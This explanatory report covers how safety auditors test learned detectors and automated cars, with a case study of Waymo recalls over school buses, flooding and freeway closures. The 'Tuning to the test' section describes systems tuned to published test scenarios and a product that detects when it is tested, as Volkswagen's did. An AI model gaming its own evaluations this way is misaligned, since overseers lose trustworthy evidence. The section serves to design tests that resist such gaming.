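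These test bodies suit laser scanners well. Whether a scanner detects an object depends mainly on the object's size, distance and reflectance, so a thin, dark cylinder is close to the worst case. A scanner that detects the cylinder at 3 m will almost certainly detect a thicker, brighter leg at the same distance. Mirrors and retro-reflective material are exceptions, and the scanner cannot detect anything outside its plane, such as another truck's raised forks.

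For a neural network, there is no fixed order of objects from hard to easy to detect. It may miss the test cylinder, which doesn't look like a person, and still detect people well. If the developer adds pictures of cylinders to the training data, the network will pass the test but may still miss a worker kneeling beside a pallet. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the network detects people in different postures. The cylinders remain useful for checking that the system also stops for objects the network can't classify, and for confirming each morning that the camera works.

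IEC TS 62998 is a better starting point for cameras with learned detectors and for combinations of sensors, because it covers safety sensors that don't fit an existing product standard. The manufacturer has to state which objects the sensor detects, in which surroundings and how dependably. An auditor can use that statement to define slices and test the detector on people who are standing, crouching, lying down or carrying boxes, seen from the height of the machine's camera.

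The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, sets out when an outside body must review this evidence. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent notified body must assess safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and it can refuse a certificate. It is debatable whether that phrase covers a network that stops learning before sale, as most detectors do. If it doesn't, many of the systems discussed here could avoid independent assessment.

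A manufacturer can also avoid the check by using the network only for navigation and leaving emergency stops to a scanner. This design is sensible for people at floor level, but the auditor should then look for hazards outside the scanner's plane, which only the unassessed network can detect.

### Tuning to the test

Morrison says he wants objective standards so that a manufacturer "can know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". The main objection to this kind of test is that a manufacturer who knows its exact contents can prepare the car for the test rather than for real roads. In the worst case, the product detects the test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did with emissions tests. More often, engineers collect data and adjust thresholds until the car stops for the standard dummy, and then have little reason to keep improving it.

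The Honda CR-V's good night-time rating and its failures with reflective clothing fit this pattern. But they don't show that Honda tuned the car to the rating, because a detector trained on too few examples of road workers could produce the same results.

Tuning a car to stop for a child dummy behind parked cars is useful if the improvement carries over to real children. An auditor can check this by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the dummy's coat or its starting position. If a car passes 95% of the published runs but only 70% of the altered ones, much of the improvement was specific to the test.

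Random selection makes it less worthwhile to prepare a car only for specific test scenarios. Suppose a car fails 40 of a tester's 200 possible scenarios. If the tester always uses the same ten and has published them, the manufacturer can make sure that none of the 40 failures is among them, and the car passes every time. If the tester draws 15 of the 200 at random on the day, the car has only about a 3% chance of avoiding all its failures. FMVSS 127 does this in a small way by letting the tester choose the speed, and Euro NCAP varies more conditions.

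But a random draw will probably miss a narrow blind spot. If the car fails only two of the 200 scenarios, a random draw of 15 has about a 15% chance of including at least one of them. The tester should therefore reserve some runs for scenarios chosen from a hazard list or from reported near misses.

Keeping the scenarios secret has drawbacks. Manufacturers may fairly complain if one car gets easier scenarios than a competitor's, and US law requires federal vehicle standards to be stated in objective terms. Secrecy also becomes less effective with repeated testing, because a manufacturer that fails a hidden test learns what was in it and after a few attempts can tune to that test too.

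A regulator can meet most of these objections by publishing the full range of scenarios, the pass mark and the rule for selecting scenarios, but waiting until test day to make the selection, with a new one for each attempt. The manufacturer then knows what the car must be able to do, which is the certainty Morrison wants, but can't predict which cases it will face. NHTSA's research on augmented reality tests, which combine virtual and physical objects, could make the extra variety affordable. The virtual pedestrians would have to produce realistic sensor data, or manufacturers would be tuning their cars to the graphics.

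The UN regulation avoids a fixed test, but the manufacturer assembles the evidence and can leave out scenarios where its car does badly. An authority can counter this by asking for additional tests, as long as it chooses them itself and doesn't announce them months ahead.

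## Do repairs and restrictions work after deployment?

US regulators learn about most failures of automated cars after the cars are in service. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, filed several recalls in 2025 and 2026. Waymo owns its fleet, so it can update every car or keep the cars off certain roads without waiting for customers to visit a garage. In two of these recalls, similar failures still happened after the repair.

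### How failures reach NHTSA

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA the same day, filed the required report five days later, and said the child had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation.

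The order covers crashes, so a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't trigger a report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the opening summary for its school-bus investigation, lists "media reports" as the reason for investigating. An Atlanta television station had shown a video of one case that September, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Austin's school district then sent evidence of 19 more. Anyone can file a complaint with NHTSA, but an empty taxi has no passenger to file one, so bystanders' videos and the company's own records matter more.

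An investigation can go through several stages.

| Stage | What happens | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | NHTSA collects reports and questions the manufacturer | NHTSA closes the case or upgrades it |
| Engineering analysis | NHTSA studies the cause, frequency and danger in more depth | NHTSA closes the case or seeks a recall |
| Recall | The manufacturer describes the defect and provides a remedy | The manufacturer completes the remedy |
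| Recall query | NHTSA checks whether the recall was adequate | NHTSA closes the query or seeks further action |

The investigation of Tesla's FSD in poor visibility has reached the second stage. A manufacturer can file a recall at any time, and news reports call it "voluntary" if NHTSA did not order it. A recall often ends the investigation. Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) describes an earlier Waymo case that began with 22 reports, including 17 collisions. NHTSA closed it after 14 months without further action, citing two recalls and its own analysis.

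### Waymo and stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the Waymo software release that contained the fault |
| 22 September | First incident that Waymo later linked to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the repair |
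| 20 November | Austin's school district asks Waymo to stop driving while students get on and off buses |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes another school bus in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a recall query |

By early December 2025, Austin's school district had counted 20 violations by Waymo robotaxis passing stopped school buses, and Atlanta's had counted six. The Austin district's letter, quoted by NPR, describes a car that drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving during the hours the district requested, whether it had a software fix, and whether it planned a recall. A district spokesman told CBS News that Waymo "refused to cease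 operations" during those hours (CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025)).

Waymo explains the fault in the recall report it filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars are programmed to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

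### Perception, prediction or planning?

Waymo attributes this fault to prediction and planning. The car recognized the bus well enough to stop or slow down. It then wrongly predicted that it was blocking someone, and its planner prioritized clearing the path over waiting. The repair changed that priority. Waymo also says that the sensors and software for detecting pedestrians were fully functional throughout.

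But the recall report doesn't explain all the known incidents. It links 12 citations to the fault, while the two school districts had counted 26 incidents. Some of those may not have led to a citation, but others may have had a different cause. Waymo's engineers found the fault while investigating "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which implies that some cars had done so before. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six Atlanta cases since May, and any that happened before the August release can't be due to it.

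Perception could have contributed to the incident that prompted the investigation. In its December letter to Waymo, NHTSA describes a car that came out of a side street on the right of the bus, passed in front of the bus and turned left around it. The stop arm was on the other side of the bus, so the car may not have had the arm in view at first. Without the car's logs, outsiders can't tell whether the car missed the signals or detected them and drove on.

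The incident on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the repair, involved a person's mistake. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. The question suggests that the software was unsure what it had detected, although it might ask for confirmation routinely. The November repair probably could not have prevented this, because a rule about waiting for school buses doesn't help once a person has told the car it needn't wait. The NTSB's account is preliminary and names no probable cause.

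### What the recall query shows

NHTSA opened the query because "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The remedy date was 17 November 2025. The query, which The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* lists as RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles. dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) also gives 2,895 as the number repaired, but Waymo's recall report gives 3,067.

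The repair may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it, because the period after it was much longer. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the 13 weeks between the August release and the remedy date, and 30 in the roughly 38 school weeks since, 60% would have happened after the repair, but the rate would have fallen from about 1.5 a week to 0.8. If the fleet also drove more after the repair, the risk per bus encounter would have fallen further.

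That would still be a poor result for a recall meant to remove the defect. Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" and has received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car is cited only if a camera or witness records the violation. If later changes did solve the problem, that would suggest the November 2025 repair was not enough on its own.

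### Restricting service while the software changes

In 2026, Waymo filed recalls over flooded roads and closed freeway lanes. In both cases it restricted where the cars could drive before it had a software repair. The table compares these recalls with the one over school buses.

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall report | 10 December 2025 | 6 May 2026 | 2 July 2026 |
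| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Interim limit | None in the recall report | Weather and map limits from 20 April | Freeway restrictions from 19 May |
| Stated cause | Wrong prediction and wrong priority | Car detected the water but only slowed down | Wrong priority, failure to recognize the zone, or both |
| Software repair | 5–17 November 2025 | Still in development when Waymo filed | 16–29 June 2026 |
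| What happened later | Most reported incidents came after the repair | Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May | More cars entered a closed zone in November |

The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross but drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This suggests the fault was in planning, since a better water detector would not have changed the decision to keep going.

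On the same day, Waymo barred its cars from higher-speed roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. This kind of limit depends on accurate forecasts and maps rather than on the car recognizing deep water. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the first limit was apparently too narrow. NHTSA also told Waymo to amend its recall report because the report did not describe a final remedy.

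Perception probably played a larger part in the construction-zone recall. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April "did not recognize" ramp closure signs and drove past them, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. Waymo attributed this to software that wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognize the construction zone. This wording leaves open whether the cars failed to detect the zone or detected it and drove in.

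These 13 events happened on only three dates. If several cars entered the same closure, they were not independent trials. A few weeks without such an event are therefore weak evidence that a repair worked, because the cars may not have met another closure of the kind that caused the problem.

Waymo began updating its software on 16 June and started to return to freeways nine days later. The update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them a higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

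California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions". Waymo also suspended its freeway service in other states. A freeway ban is easier to enforce than a weather limit because the car only has to identify the road it is on.

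On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, which cover 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One again concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November. An auditor would need to know whether the software lost track of the officer, which is a tracking fault, or kept the track but dropped the instruction, which is a planning fault, but the published account doesn't include this.

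### How a low crash rate can hide a specific failure

Waymo's overall safety record is strong. In late 2025 it reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates. NPR notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that its cars are safer. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) gives newer company figures of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found from federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled the previous year, but Waymo had also put more cars on the road.

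Driverless cars could still have a persistent failure despite these figures, because a crash rate, like a detection rate, is an average. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance, one of them in a closed construction lane. Over the same distance, driverless cars have 18, four of them in closed lanes. They have 82% fewer crashes overall but four times as many in closed lanes. Driverless cars avoid the crashes people cause by driving drunk or looking at a phone, which can more than make up for a weakness that few human drivers have.

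Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus violations, so they don't affect its crash rate. Even if one in a hundred such violations injured a child, we would expect about 0.3 injuries from the 26 reported cases. Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week at the time, so its injury rate would hardly change.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Five other vehicles drove past the same bus in Austin on 12 January. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers do this before it decided on a recall, but the recall report doesn't give the comparison. A fair comparison would count violations per encounter with a stopped bus, for both human drivers and Waymo's cars.

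The crash figures are still a good reason to keep restrictions narrow. If Waymo stopped all service, many of its passengers would travel in cars with human drivers, and more people might get hurt. A narrow restriction, such as keeping the cars away from school-bus routes at pick-up and drop-off times, would preserve most of the safety benefit.

### How to audit a repair

Waymo's school-bus report says only that the update followed "successful validation". It doesn't say what Waymo tested, how many tests it ran or what result would have stopped the release, all of which an outside audit would need.

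The auditor should first replay the original failures with the repaired software. The replay should start from the raw sensor data where possible, because a replay that starts from the old list of detected objects can't test perception. Any replay becomes less realistic once the new software drives differently from the old, since the recorded traffic can't react. That matters little while the car waits for a bus, but if the car changes lanes, the auditor needs a simulation in which other vehicles respond. For the January incident, the auditor would also have to test remote assistants by showing them recordings of buses and measuring how often and how quickly they answer correctly.

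Passing the replay shows that the repair handles cases the engineers already know, as in Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, so the auditor needs variants that the developer has not used. For the school-bus fault, these could include approaches from the front, from behind and from a side street, with other cars driving past the bus or an ambulance waiting behind the Waymo car. The ambulance matters because the original fault occurred when the software classified the car as blocking a priority vehicle. The Phoenix and Bay Area incidents also show why variants are necessary, since a car that now obeys ramp closure signs may still drive between cones.

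Next, the auditor has to check that the repair has not made anything else worse. A car that waits more readily for school buses might also block an ambulance, or stop behind a parked bus with its lights off. The best check is to run the old and new software on the same scenarios and count both the failures repaired and the failures introduced. Suppose the old version fails 60 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one fails 40. The new version might have repaired 45 failures and introduced 25 others, 20 of them involving ambulances. The developer should repeat this check for every release, since the school-bus fault came from an update to a feature already in use.

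Finally, the auditor should decide before the release what failure rate on the road would mean that the repair has failed. If the expected number of failures over some period is $\lambda$, and failures are independent, the chance of at least $k$ of them is

$$P(X \ge k) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^i}{i!} .$$

Suppose the old software illegally passed 20 buses in every 100,000 encounters, and the repair is meant to cut this to two. The auditor might declare the repair a failure if the cars illegally pass six or more buses in the first 100,000 encounters. A repair that works as intended would have a 1.7% chance of failing this test. One that only halved the old rate would fail it 93% of the time, and one that changed nothing would almost certainly fail.

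The count of encounters with school buses has to be reliable. If the car doesn't recognize a bus, its log may not record the encounter, and the failure will then be missing from the data. School districts' route records and bus cameras can provide an independent check, but traffic citations alone are too incomplete.

The auditor and the company should also agree beforehand on what happens if the repair fails. In Austin, the district and Waymo were still arguing about restricted hours after the repair was complete. Under an agreed limit of six violations, Waymo could have had to keep its cars off school-bus routes during those hours after the sixth, until it had a better repair.
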